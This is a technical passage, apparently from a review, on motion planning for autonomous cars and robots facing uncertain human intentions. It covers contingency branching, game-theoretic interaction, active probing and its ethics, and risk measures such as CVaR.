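The planner also has to estimate when the intention will become clear. *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024), by the same group as the merging study, does this by comparing the positions predicted for each intention. The plan branches once those positions are far enough apart, relative to their spread, for the car to tell which intention is correct. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to stand still or walk at 1.4 metres per second, and each predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.35 metres. After half a second the two predictions are 0.7 metres apart, and a guess based on her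 position would be wrong 16% of the time. After a full second it would be wrong 2.3% of the time. The acceptable error rate depends on how serious a mistake would be, which a distance threshold doesn't take into account.

Sometimes the intention becomes clear too late. In one of Bouzidi and colleagues' simulations, a car was turning at a junction with 12 other road users. Their method estimated that the car needed 1.7 seconds to be sure enough of what the others would do, but its chosen plan allowed only 0.9 seconds. They found this limit by working backwards from the end of the plan to the last moment when the car could still have a position and speed that left every continuation possible. The planner then replaced the fastest continuation with a more cautious one that allowed a longer wait, and the car completed the turn. Without this step, it failed to cross. In the same scene, the car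 crashed when its planner followed the most likely future, and it got stuck at the entrance to the junction when its planner used a single trajectory for every future.

### From separate paths to branching trees

Hardy and Campbell (2013), in *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, developed an early contingency planner for cars driving close to other cars whose intentions are uncertain. It optimized several paths with the same beginning, each for a different set of predictions, and limited the probability of a collision.

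*PODDP* (Qiu, Zhao and Baker, 2019) keeps more of the POMDP by updating the belief about an intention in steps, rather than assuming that the intention becomes fully known at a single moment. For each possible intention, the planner works out the most likely next observation, updates the belief with Bayes' rule and branches again. A driver who has slowed a little might therefore have a 70% probability of yielding at one point in the tree and 95% at the next. This lets the planner account for the benefit of actions that reveal an intention, but with two intentions and five rounds of observation the tree already has 32 endings. To reduce the computation, the tree branches less often than the car adjusts its controls. The method did better than both planning for the most likely state and making one plan based on the average cost across all states. It also completed simulated lane changes by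 inferring whether another driver meant to yield.

Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control*, combined branching with model predictive control, a standard engineering method in which a controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. They modeled the other driver as choosing from a short list of behaviors, such as holding speed, slowing down or changing lanes. The tree of possible futures branched at regular intervals, so the driver could switch behaviors partway through. The probability of each branch depended on the ego vehicle's planned position, so the plan could account for a driver becoming more likely to yield once the ego vehicle was ahead.

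LookOut, also from 2021, brought contingency planning into a learned system that predicts several futures. According to Zheng and colleagues, it assumed other road users would follow fixed forecasts whatever the car did. Bagnell described the same flaw with Alice's merge.

### Driving past people who might cross

Phiquepal and Toussaint tested their planner on a simulated street with pedestrians along both sides. It controlled only the car's speed and replanned ten times a second. Each plan covered five seconds, and all its branches shared the first second. The planner penalized acceleration and any difference from the desired speed. As a strict constraint, the car had to be able to stop for anyone who might cross, however unlikely a crossing was.

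They compared it with a planner that prepared to stop for every pedestrian whose intention was uncertain, and with an ideal planner that knew in advance who would cross. Each result comes from 30 minutes of simulated driving. The table gives average speeds in metres per second:

| Pedestrians per km | Share who cross | Stop for all | Two branches | Five branches | Intentions known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
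| 20 | 5% | 7.8 | 10.7 | Not tested | 12.6 |
| 80 | 1% | 5.0 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 12.4 |
| 80 | 5% | 4.3 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| 80 | 25% | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Branching helped most when few people crossed. On the quieter street, it cut the average cost from 65.9 to 30.8, compared with 15.5 when the car knew everyone's intentions. Branching helped less when a quarter of the pedestrians crossed, because the car usually had to slow down anyway. With four pedestrians in range, there was a 68% chance that at least one would cross.

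Most of the benefit came from the second branch. On the busy street with 5% crossing, two branches reduced the cost from 103.1 to 74.6, and five reduced it only to 66.4 while increasing the planning time from 10 to 20 milliseconds.

These results show how much a car can gain over worst-case planning, but Phiquepal and Toussaint didn't test contingency planning here against planning only for the most likely intention. The pedestrians' intentions also didn't depend on what the car did. A real pedestrian may decide to cross because she sees the car slowing down, and Phiquepal and Toussaint acknowledge that their planner can't anticipate this.

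### Generating the branches with a neural network

*CoPlanner* uses diffusion models, which produce a plausible result by removing random noise step by step. One network jointly generates possible four-second openings, or initial movements, for the ego vehicle and surrounding traffic. The planner discards any that fail a check on safety, traffic rules, comfort and progress, and brakes hard if none pass. A second network extends up to three remaining openings to eight seconds, each in three ways. It restores the opening at every step of the noise removal, so all three versions begin with the same movements.

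On nuPlan's 1,118 regular scenes with reactive traffic, CoPlanner scored 93.1, compared with 92.9 for an earlier diffusion-based planner. On the 272 hardest scenes, it scored 78.6, behind the earlier planner's 82.0 and Hi-Drive's 81.3. Generating the opening separately seems to help more than scoring several futures. Separate generation raised the score on the regular scenes from 75.3 to 79.0 without the final refinement step that both planners can use. With refinement, the version that scored several futures reached 93.1, and the best version that scored only one reached 93.0.

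CoPlanner's scoring method may explain part of this. It tests each candidate path against all three futures and chooses the one with the best average score. The path stays the same in every future, so the score doesn't account for the car's ability to respond differently once it knows more. This makes the method closer to choosing one trajectory for all futures than to the optimization at the start of this section.

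Three futures are also very few, since a future with a 10% chance of happening will be missing from three random samples 73% of the time. The *CoPlanner* paper lists the equal weighting of futures and the fixed branching time of four seconds among its limitations. In four seconds, the car in the crosswalk example would travel 40 metres and pass the pedestrian.

### When the intention stays unclear

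A pedestrian may hesitate for longer than the plan expects. Replanning helps, but if every new plan assumes that her intention will be clear in one second, the car can keep approaching while she hesitates. The constraint that the car must be able to stop limits how far it can go, but if that constraint allows braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car's only remaining option may be an emergency stop.

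Zheng and colleagues describe a 2025 method, Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization, that optimizes the path together with the branching time, the moment when the car commits. The planner can accept a slower start if waiting is worth it. The method still depends on good forecasts of what the car will learn and when.

People's intentions also become clear at different times. With only one branching time, a car must either wait until the last person's intention is clear or commit before then. Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, gave each person a separate branching time in a game-theoretic planner where the other people also choose their best moves. They simulated a robot that had to get past two people, one behind the other, the second of whom started moving later. In 100 paired trials, separate branching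 times raised the success rate from 66% to 94%.

The remaining failures mostly happened when the two people were close together and the second moved late. Sometimes the robot stopped with no way through. In other cases the solver ran out of time before reaching a consistent plan, and the robot came too close to someone. Each plan took 0.46 seconds on average, while the simulation advanced in 0.2-second steps, so the method isn't yet fast enough to run in real time on that hardware.

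### More people, more branches

A planner that gives every combination of intentions its own branch needs 16 branches for four people with two options each. Lechardoy and colleagues' planner handled a highway scene of that size, but typically took 2.14 seconds per plan. Chen and colleagues limited their planner to one other road user for this reason.

One reply is to build branches only for differences that matter to the car. Phiquepal and Toussaint needed only one branch for each pedestrian who might be the nearest to cross, plus one for a clear road, because a car that stops for the nearest pedestrian also stops before reaching the others. If three pedestrians each have a 15% chance of crossing, the four branches have probabilities of 15%, 13%, 11% and 61%. This doesn't work when the car has to steer around obstacles. In a second experiment, where the obstacles might have been false detections,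 two obstacles already required four branches.

In *Clustering obstacle predictions to improve contingency planning for autonomous road vehicles* (2011), Hardy and Campbell grouped similar predictions to limit the number of paths. This risks dropping a prediction that looks similar to the others but would have led to a collision. Bouzidi and colleagues instead compare the space each prediction leaves free for the ego vehicle. If two predictions leave nearly the same space free, they share a branch that uses only the space free under both, so the plan is safe for either.

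That protection is incomplete, however, because the planner keeps at most two or three groups, choosing those with the highest total probability. The probabilities come from MTR, whose training makes them unreliable.

The method in *Multi-modal Integrated Prediction and Decision-making with Adaptive Interaction Modality Explorations* (2024) adds a branching point to its tree only where the forecast's uncertainty is about to exceed a set limit, so the tree stays small when traffic is predictable.

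Planners can also optimize the branches in parallel. Phiquepal and Toussaint optimize each branch separately, average the openings of the resulting plans, and penalize each branch for departing from that average. The openings usually match after 10 to 30 rounds. With 600 branches, this took 1.8 seconds, compared with 14.3 for a standard solver, but the standard solver was faster with fewer than about 400 branches. Parallel computing therefore speeds up planning with large trees, but it is still too slow for use in traffic.

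### Missing and unlikely branches

The safety constraints don't cover anyone who does something the plan has no branch for, such as the pedestrian who steps out to open a car door. Zheng and colleagues stress that these planners' guarantees apply only to the futures in the tree. They recommend ending every branch in a state from which the car can remain safe, and adding a separate layer that can trigger a verified emergency manoeuvre.

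*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) presents a planner that calculates everywhere a hidden road user could move to. According to Zheng and colleagues, the planner always leaves the car able to brake in time if someone appears, without driving as if someone were certainly there. Another system in the review uses a language model to choose a response to scenes unlike its training data, while a branching planner keeps safe fallback paths available until the model has finished.

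A planner can also include an intention on its list but give it too little weight. Chen and colleagues treat a collision as a penalty and multiply it by the branch's probability, so a penalty of 1,000 in a branch with a probability of 0.1% counts for only 1. If the real probability is 1%, the planner has given the collision a tenth of the weight it should have. Their remedy is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. When CVaR is set to consider the worst 10% of outcomes, the branch can count for up to ten times its stated probability. *RACP* (2024) adds a risk measure that also accounts for how severe a collision would be.

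Phiquepal and Toussaint avoid the problem by requiring every branch to be safe, whatever its probability. The probabilities then affect only comfort and progress, so the planner may still plan very hard braking in an unlikely branch. The constraint also slows the car for people who almost certainly won't cross. On the busy street where only 1% of pedestrians crossed, the car with five branches averaged 8.6 metres per second, compared with 12.4 when it was given their intentions.

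## What changes when people react to the car?

A planner that treats people as moving obstacles can get stuck even with exact predictions of where they will go. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or swerves around people who would have let it through.

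### Why better forecasts don't cure it

Uncertainty looks like the obvious cause. A forecast of where someone will be spreads out with time, and after a few seconds the possible positions of 20 people can cover a whole room. Many researchers therefore tried to make the forecasts sharper. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed why that isn't enough. Suppose the robot knows the exact path $\bar z_i$ that each of $n$ people will take. The cost of its own path $f_R$ is then

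$$J(f_R) = c(f_R, \bar z_1, \dots, \bar z_n)$$

where $c$ adds up the length of the path and the penalties for collisions. The floor area is fixed and each extra person uses up some of it, so the lowest possible cost rises with $n$ until no acceptable path is left. Uncertain forecasts make this worse, because they mark more of the floor as possibly occupied, but perfect ones don't prevent it. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot into a long detour, although they would step apart for anyone coming the other way.

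The same thing happens in traffic. Suppose a car is trying to join a queue moving at 5 metres per second, with gaps of 8 metres between vehicles. The car is 5 metres long and needs 2 metres clear at each end, for a total of 9 metres. If every driver holds the forecast speed, no gap will be long enough. But if one driver slows by half a metre per second for two seconds, the gap ahead of that driver grows to 9 metres.

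Trautman's remedy is to forecast the robot and the people together:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\, p(f_R \mid z)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f_i \mid z)$$

Here $z$ is everything observed so far, and the terms on the right are separate forecasts for the robot and each person. The function $\psi$ lowers the probability of any combination of paths that brings two of them too close. For each pair at each moment, it multiplies the probability by $1 - \alpha e^{-d^2/2h^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. With $\alpha = 0.99$ and $h = 0.5$ metres, that factor is 0.17 at 0.3 metres and 0.99 at 1.5 metres. The robot finds the most probable combination and takes the next step of its own path from that combination. The planner can now find a combination in which two people each move over slightly and the robot passes between them, because that combination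 has a high probability.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reported 488 runs in which a robot had to cross 6 metres of a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot was about the height of a child and wore a sun hat so that people would notice it. A run counted as unsafe if the operator had to stop the robot to prevent a likely collision.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowding |
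|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint forecast, one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint forecast, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The last column adjusts for crowd density, because the planner with separate forecasts happened to face denser crowds. It weights both planners' failure rates at each density by how often the planner with separate forecasts faced that density. After this adjustment, modelling cooperation halves the failure rate, compared with a threefold reduction in the raw figures. Some densities had only a handful of runs, so the adjusted figures are rough.

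The robot with separate forecasts often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, but couldn't steer precisely enough to do so safely. A simpler planner, which only adjusted its speed along a straight line, was always safe but stopped making progress at densities above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, all the planners that tried to steer through the crowd failed consistently.

### Forecasts that depend on the car's plan

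Bagnell's example of Alice, who would slow down for a merging car if it pulled out, suggests a simpler change. The planner can ask for a new forecast for each plan $u$ it is considering, and choose

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \sum_y p(y \mid x, u)\, C(u, y)$$

where $x$ is the current scene, $y$ is what the other people do and $C$ is the cost. An ordinary planner uses $p(y \mid x)$, which is the same for every plan.

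For robots moving through crowds, Trautman rejected a model that assumes everyone gives way to whatever path the robot picks. He argued that it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. A forecasting model trained on recorded traffic doesn't have to assume this, but it can learn the same error from the recordings.

Suppose 60% of drivers will let a car in and 40% won't. Human drivers watch first, and merge almost only in front of people who have already begun to slow. In recordings of human driving, perhaps 98% of the drivers who had someone merge in front of them yielded. A network that misses the early slowing will wrongly learn that merging causes 98% of drivers to yield. If a car relies on this prediction and merges without watching, 40% of drivers won't yield. Searching over many plans makes the error more damaging, because the planner tends to select plans whose predicted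 outcomes are too optimistic.

### A leader and a follower

Another approach is to model why people respond as they do. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, treated the other driver as someone who picks the best response to the car's plan:

$$u_H^*(x,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,u_R,u_H)$$

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x,u_R,u_H^*(x,u_R)\big)$$

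$R_H$ is the person's reward, which covers things like keeping up speed and avoiding collisions, and $R_R$ is the car's. The planner tries a plan, works out the person's best response, scores the pair and adjusts the plan. $R_H$ was learned through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains recorded human driving. This step assumed that people are only noisily optimal, so that a path's probability is proportional to $e^{R_H}$.

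The car merged in front of a person to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. In user studies, Sadigh and colleagues found that the car could change people's driving in the ways it planned. Human drivers do similar things. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a driver nudging into the next lane so that the cars there slow down.

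*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points out two weaknesses. The model assumes that the person knows the car's whole plan and treats it as fixed, but a real driver sees only the first moments of a merge and may think she can still discourage it. Some of the manoeuvres also occurred because the car's reward included a term for reducing the person's speed.

### When neither side leads

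If both sides choose at once, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. With $J^i$ for the cost to road user $i$ and $\tau^i$ for that user's path, each path must satisfy

$$\tau^{i*} \in \arg\min_{\tau^i} J^i(\tau^i, \tau^{-i*})$$

given everyone else's paths $\tau^{-i*}$. A small merging game, with invented costs, shows how this works. The first number in each cell is the car's cost and the second is the other driver's.

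| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | 100, 100 | 0, 2 |
| Car yields | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has three equilibria. In the first, the car goes and the driver yields. In the second, the driver goes and the car yields. In the third, each goes at random about 3% of the time, so collisions are very rare, but both wait 94% of the time. The leader-follower model avoids the ambiguity about which equilibrium will occur by assuming that the car moves first and the driver knows it. The car then always goes and the driver yields, because yielding has a cost of 2 and colliding has a cost of 100.

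Real drivers also care, to different degrees, about other people's delays. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, represents this as an angle $\varphi$ in the person's reward:

$$U = \cos\varphi \; r_{\text{own}} + \sin\varphi \; r_{\text{other}}$$

A driver with an angle of zero considers only their own reward, and a driver with an angle of 45 degrees weighs their own and the other person's equally. If letting a car in delays a driver by 2 seconds and saves the car 6, the driver prefers to let it in when $6\sin\varphi > 2\cos\varphi$, or at any angle above about 18 degrees. The angle is a trait of the driver, so the car can estimate it from how the driver has treated others.

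Games over continuous paths take a lot of computation to solve, so early planners covered only a short period, and the benefit of a manoeuvre may come later than that. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) solves a simplified game over a longer period and uses the result to score the end of a detailed short plan. In one simulated merge, the car started behind a human-driven car in the next lane. The short-term planner overtook but never merged, while both versions of the hierarchical planner overtook and merged in front.

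The difference from the leader-follower planner shows in how the plan improves. Changing the car's plan affects its reward directly, and also through the person's response:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The second term measures the car's influence on the person. The hierarchical planner sets this term to zero in its detailed plan and alternates between updating the car's path and the person's, so its influence on people comes from the longer-horizon game. It can still behave badly, as in an overtaking test where one of its strategies was to tailgate the person to get them to change lanes.

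### Moving in order to find out

The car can also learn about people's intentions from how they react to it. A car that stays in its lane can learn almost nothing about whether the driver alongside would let it in, because considerate and aggressive drivers both hold their speed. If the car starts to move over, the two kinds of driver react differently. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes a related mistake, in which a car holding up a faster driver infers that the driver wants to travel at the car's speed.

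Probing means moving so that someone's response reveals their intention or a lasting trait. To encourage it, Sadigh and colleagues gave the car a reward for becoming less uncertain:

$$r_R = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

$H(b)$ is the entropy of the car's belief, which is zero when one possibility has probability 1 and highest when all possibilities are equally likely. $\lambda$ sets the weight of progress relative to learning.

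Suppose another driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, so the entropy over her state is 1 bit. When the car edges into the intersection, attentive drivers brake 80% of the time and distracted ones 10%. If she brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to 89%, and if she doesn't, it falls to 18%. Averaged over both outcomes, the entropy drops to about 0.6 bits. If the car had waited where neither kind of driver would react, the entropy would have stayed at 1 bit.

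In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the simulated car learned to inch forward at an intersection to see whether it could go. It did so without being told to, because this was the easiest way to get an informative reaction. Active probing of this kind gave significantly better estimates of driving style and attention than watching did.

If the car is rewarded for certainty, it gains as much from learning something useless as from learning something that changes its plan. Control engineers have long studied a more exact alternative called dual control, in which every action both steers a system and reveals how it behaves. If the plan includes the car's own future belief updates, information has value only when it leads to a better action later, as in the Bellman equation for a POMDP, so the planner needs no separate reward for information.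 Hu and Fisac's 2022 paper *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* made this practical for simulated driving by sampling possible reactions and belief updates, then optimizing over the resulting tree. But the tree grows quickly, which limits how many reactions the planner can consider.

### What probing achieved in tests

Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested when probing helps. Ten licensed drivers drove in a simulator alongside a second car that an experimenter controlled. Each drove eight times in an aggressive style and eight in a conservative one. The researchers trained a model of both styles on these 160 drives. Its predictions were poor when it left out what the second car had just done, and improved sharply when it included the last two steps.

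They then ran 200 simulations in each of six scenarios, randomly choosing an aggressive or conservative driver for each run. In three scenarios, the car started slowly or at a safe distance. Probing made it considerably faster than a planner that waited, and fewer than 2% of runs had a near miss, defined as coming within a second of a collision at current speeds. In the other three, the cars started close together and fast. Probing still saved time but caused many near misses. At the intersection, near misses were more frequent than the 35% an older study recorded at a real urban junction. The human participants had also said they felt unsafe when the other car changed lanes so close to them.

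The remedy was to multiply the reward for learning by the planner's confidence that a careful human would make the same move in that situation. This factor is 1% with no demonstrations of a move, 50% after five and 90% after 45. The guided car probed when there was room and otherwise mostly waited, and it had far fewer near misses. A fixed rule of probing for the first two steps caused many near misses in the close-range scenarios, so the benefit depended on when the car probed. However, the simulated drivers followed the same model the planner used, which makes planning easier than it would be with real drivers.

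A February 2026 planner puts an explicit limit on the worst outcomes of each probe. Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, compared it with three others, including the one by Wang and colleagues, in 500 simulated runs per scenario:

| Planner | Merged | Time to merge | Crossed junction | Time to cross |
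|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, no risk limit (Wang and colleagues) | 82% | 6.8 s | 78% | 8.0 s |
| Risk limit, no probing | 87% | 4.7 s | 84% | 5.8 s |
| Probing with multimodal prediction | 92% | 5.3 s | 88% | 6.8 s |
| Probing with a risk limit | 96% | 2.0 s | 94% | 4.1 s |

These differences are too large to be chance, but the simulated drivers reacted predictably to every probe, which is the best case for a method that depends on reactions. Even so, the new planner failed in 20 merges and 30 crossings. Chakravarty and colleagues report that failures occurred in dense, very fast traffic, where a probe might not reveal that a driver was aggressive and the car sometimes committed to a path that ended in a crash. The new planner also left smaller gaps than the others, averaging 7.6 metres in merges compared with 8.1 to 9.8.

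Tests with a full-sized car are rarer. *A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues, 2020) reports 46 trials with a self-driving Lincoln at a virtual crosswalk. The car couldn't directly observe who the pedestrian thought would cross first, but it could change her mind. In the model, a cautious pedestrian who means to go first has a 26% chance of deciding to yield if the gap in front of the car is large, and an 86% chance if it is small. For a reckless pedestrian, the 
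chances are 10% and 70%.

Those numbers favored keeping the car's speed up. Human drivers in an earlier study usually slowed before deciding, but in simulation the planner often held a moderately high speed, which a pedestrian could read as a sign that the car would go first. In another simulation, the car could flash its headlights to tell the pedestrian to go ahead. It flashed them often, despite a penalty for each flash, and both the car and the pedestrian got across sooner.

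The researchers chose the percentages themselves, and the pedestrian in the road trials was a manikin on a remote-controlled cart. The trials show that the planner can run on a real car, but not how a person who could be hurt would respond to it.

### Games with hidden intentions

The games so far assume that the car knows what the other person wants. Contingency games, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2024, drop that assumption. For each possible intention $\theta$, the planner works out a separate game between the car and a person with that intention, and weights the car's costs by its belief $b(\theta)$:

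$$\min_{\tau^R}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,J^R(\tau^R_\theta,\tau^H_\theta), \qquad \tau^H_\theta \in \arg\min_{\tau^H} J^H(\tau^H,\tau^R_\theta;\theta)$$

As in an ordinary contingency plan, all the car's paths $\tau^R_\theta$ must be identical until the branching time. But the person in each branch responds to the car instead of following a fixed forecast. A driver who wants to go first might still brake if the car gets ahead, and a driver who means to yield might change her plan if the car is slow to move.

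In the multi-branch version that Lechardoy and colleagues published in September 2026, the planner sets a branching time for each person. It simulates how its belief would develop under each intention and finds when the belief's entropy first drops below a threshold. It uses the latest of these times so that the car doesn't commit until even the intention that takes longest to identify has become clear.

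In 100 paired trials comparing separate branching times with a single one, both methods succeeded in 62, only separate times succeeded in 32, and only a single time succeeded in 4. In the 62 trials that both completed, separate times lowered the average cost by 15% and made the controls 26% steadier. They also cut the average planning time by 73%, because the planner could solve the games for different intentions in parallel.

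The simulated people in these trials chose their moves by solving the planner's own model of them, so the only uncertainty about their behaviour was which of two intentions they had. The planner also fixes its belief and branching times before it optimizes the paths, so it can wait for information but doesn't plan movements that would reveal an intention sooner. Lechardoy and colleagues don't guarantee that the result is an equilibrium, since their solver may settle on a set of paths that only looks like one locally.

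### People who don't play the game

These methods all rely on a model of how people choose, and people on the road are often tired, distracted or bad at judging speed. The models don't need perfect rationality. Sadigh and colleagues allow for noise, Chen, Hsu and Lee learned reactions directly from drivers, and Trautman's joint forecast requires only that people tend not to walk into each other. These are improvements, but noise in the model mostly covers small departures from the best response, not a driver who never saw the car. To handle that driver, the planner must explicitly include the possibility that the person isn't reacting at all, as with the distracted driver in the probing example.

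Multiple equilibria are a problem even when drivers are perfectly rational. In the merging game, if the car and the driver each expect the other to yield, they are following different equilibria, each sensible on its own, and they crash. Traffic law and local custom usually determine which equilibrium applies, but a solver that returns the first one it finds doesn't take either into account. A car trained only against copies of itself can also settle on a convention that people don't share. A better approach is for the car to treat the equilibrium the other driver has in mind as another hidden intention, and to update its belief about it as she moves.

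The most serious danger is that the car will risk a collision because it wrongly predicts that the other driver will yield. Google's car did this in 2016 when it expected the bus to yield. With the costs in the merging game, going is worthwhile only if the probability that the driver will yield is above about 97%. The misleading forecast from recorded merges is 98%, so the car would go. If the true probability is 60%, going has an expected cost of 40, compared with 2.6 if the car yields.

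In Trautman's approach, observations eventually outweigh the prior belief that a person will make room. If she keeps coming, the robot goes around her. This worked in the cafeteria partly because the robot moved at only 0.3 metres per second and could stop in half a second, within a few centimetres. A car in traffic needs far more room to stop, so it may be too close by the time it becomes clear that someone won't yield. A car can plan to benefit from someone yielding, but it should keep a way out until she has visibly begun to yield.

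### Who bears the risk of a probe

A probe puts someone else at risk so that the car can learn something. The person in the other vehicle hasn't agreed to this and may not know it is happening. Probing is partly defensible because human drivers do it all the time, and a car that never edges forward may wait indefinitely at a busy junction. But a company that sets the probing reward too high repeats that error across its whole fleet, while a human driver who misjudges a probe does so in only one car.

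Restricting probes to moves that careful drivers make, or capping the worst outcomes, reduces the danger but doesn't settle whether probing is fair. That depends partly on the purpose of the car's actions. Edging forward to see whether another driver is paying attention may help both of them. In Wang and colleagues' system, the car first tests how fast the driver behind wants to go. If she is fast, it guides her towards the widest gap in the next lane and then brakes in front of her so that she moves over. By then the car has stopped learning about her and is using what it learned to influence what she does. Some planners add a penalty for making the other driver worse off than she would have been without the car there. This makes the planner account for her delay and discomfort, though the engineers still decide how much they count.

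### Cars that always yield

People can also influence the car. In 2018, Adam Millard-Ball, a researcher in urban planning, used game theory to argue that self-driving cars would end up yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks. Pedestrians now usually hold back because a driver might not stop, but they would not have that reason to wait for a car that reliably stops.

Suppose a pedestrian rates the harm of waiting as 1 and the harm of being hit as 10,000. If one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop, the expected harm of stepping out is 10, which is worse than waiting, so she waits. If only one robotaxi in 100,000 would fail to stop, the expected harm is 0.1, so she crosses. The more reliably cars stop, the more often she will step out in front of them. Millard-Ball thought this could benefit cities by making streets easier to walk in, but that it would slow self-driving cars down and make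 them less attractive to use.

The argument assumes that pedestrians can recognise these cars, trust them to stop and don't mind holding people up. Robotaxis are easy to recognise, and people do test machines that give way. In the Caltech cafeteria, one patron noticed that the robot was turning on the spot to find a clear path, and kept moving to stay in front of it. But many people also wait out of courtesy or because the law requires it, and both reasons still apply when the car has no driver.

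The public record on robotaxis since 2025 offers only indirect evidence about Millard-Ball's argument. Waymo's move to more assertive driving that year fits the prediction that cautious cars lose time, but pedestrians may not have been the cause, since double-parked vans and other drivers also delay a car that always gives way. A Waymo caught one pedestrian off guard on a crosswalk, which suggests that people do form expectations about these cars and that software changes can make those expectations outdated. A direct test would compare how often people step out in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars at the same crossings, and repeat the count as residents get used to robotaxis.

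## How can the risk of a plan be measured and limited?

When an autonomous car edges in front of another driver, its planner cannot be sure how that driver will respond. Most planners so far have compared plans by their average outcome across the possible responses. A plan with a good average outcome can still have a small chance of disaster, so engineers also use measures that give more weight to bad outcomes, or set a limit on how often those outcomes may happen.

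### Average, worst case and tail

Suppose plan A has a 1% chance of a collision that costs 100, and otherwise costs nothing. Plan B avoids the danger by waiting, which always costs 2. If $Z$ is the cost of a plan, five common measures compare them like this:

| Measure | Formula | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ | 1 | 2 | A |
| Collision probability | $P(\text{collision})$ | 1% | 0% | B |
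| Worst case | $\max Z$ | 100 | 2 | B |
| 95% value at risk | $\min\{z : P(Z > z) \le 0.05\}$ | 0 | 2 | A |
| CVaR, worst 5% | Average cost over the worst 5% | 20 | 2 | B |

Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that a plan exceeds no more than a given share of the time, here 5%. Plan A has a cost above zero only 1% of the time, so its 95% VaR is zero, and it would still be zero if the cost of the collision were a million.

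Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the costs in that worst share of cases. Of 10,000 runs of plan A, the worst 5% are 500 runs, made up of 100 collisions and 400 runs that cost nothing. Their average cost is 20. For a tail that contains a share $\alpha$ of the outcomes, the general formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_\tau(Z)\,d\tau = \min_w \Big\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-w,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

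where $\text{VaR}_\tau$ is the cost that the plan exceeds at most a share $\tau$ of the time. The second form is easier for a computer to minimize. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the expected cost, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. Plan A is better than plan B only if $\alpha$ is above 50%.

The choice of measure also changes what the car does at the kerb. With an observation that was right 99% of the time, slowing had an expected cost of 2.65 and stopping cost 6, so a car that minimizes expected cost slows. If it slows in 1,000 encounters, the worst 50 are one collision, at a cost of 1,001, and 49 stops that cost 7 each. Their average cost is about 27, which is more than 6, so a car that minimizes CVaR over the worst 5% stops at once. It would do the same for any $\alpha$ below about 33%. This makes the car safer, but it now stops for every pedestrian who has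 a 10% chance of crossing.

### What a sensible measure has to satisfy

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, proposed rules for choosing among such measures. They imagined an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner leave a deposit to cover whatever the robot might cost. The deposit $\rho(Z)$ is the robot's risk. They first assumed that all costs are in money, then listed six axioms:

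| Axiom | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$ | Choosing a plan that is never cheaper and sometimes dearer |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$ | Counting a certain cost, such as a toll, at more or less than its amount |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\beta Z) = \beta\rho(Z)$ for $\beta \ge 0$ | Changing the ranking of plans by switching from dollars to cents |
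| Subadditivity | $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$ | Making a danger disappear by splitting it into parts |
| Comonotone additivity | $\rho(Z + Z') = \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$ if the two costs rise and fall together | Giving credit for spreading risks that will all strike at once |
| Law invariance | Equal cost distributions have equal risk | Treating a 1% chance of a given cost differently because of what causes it |

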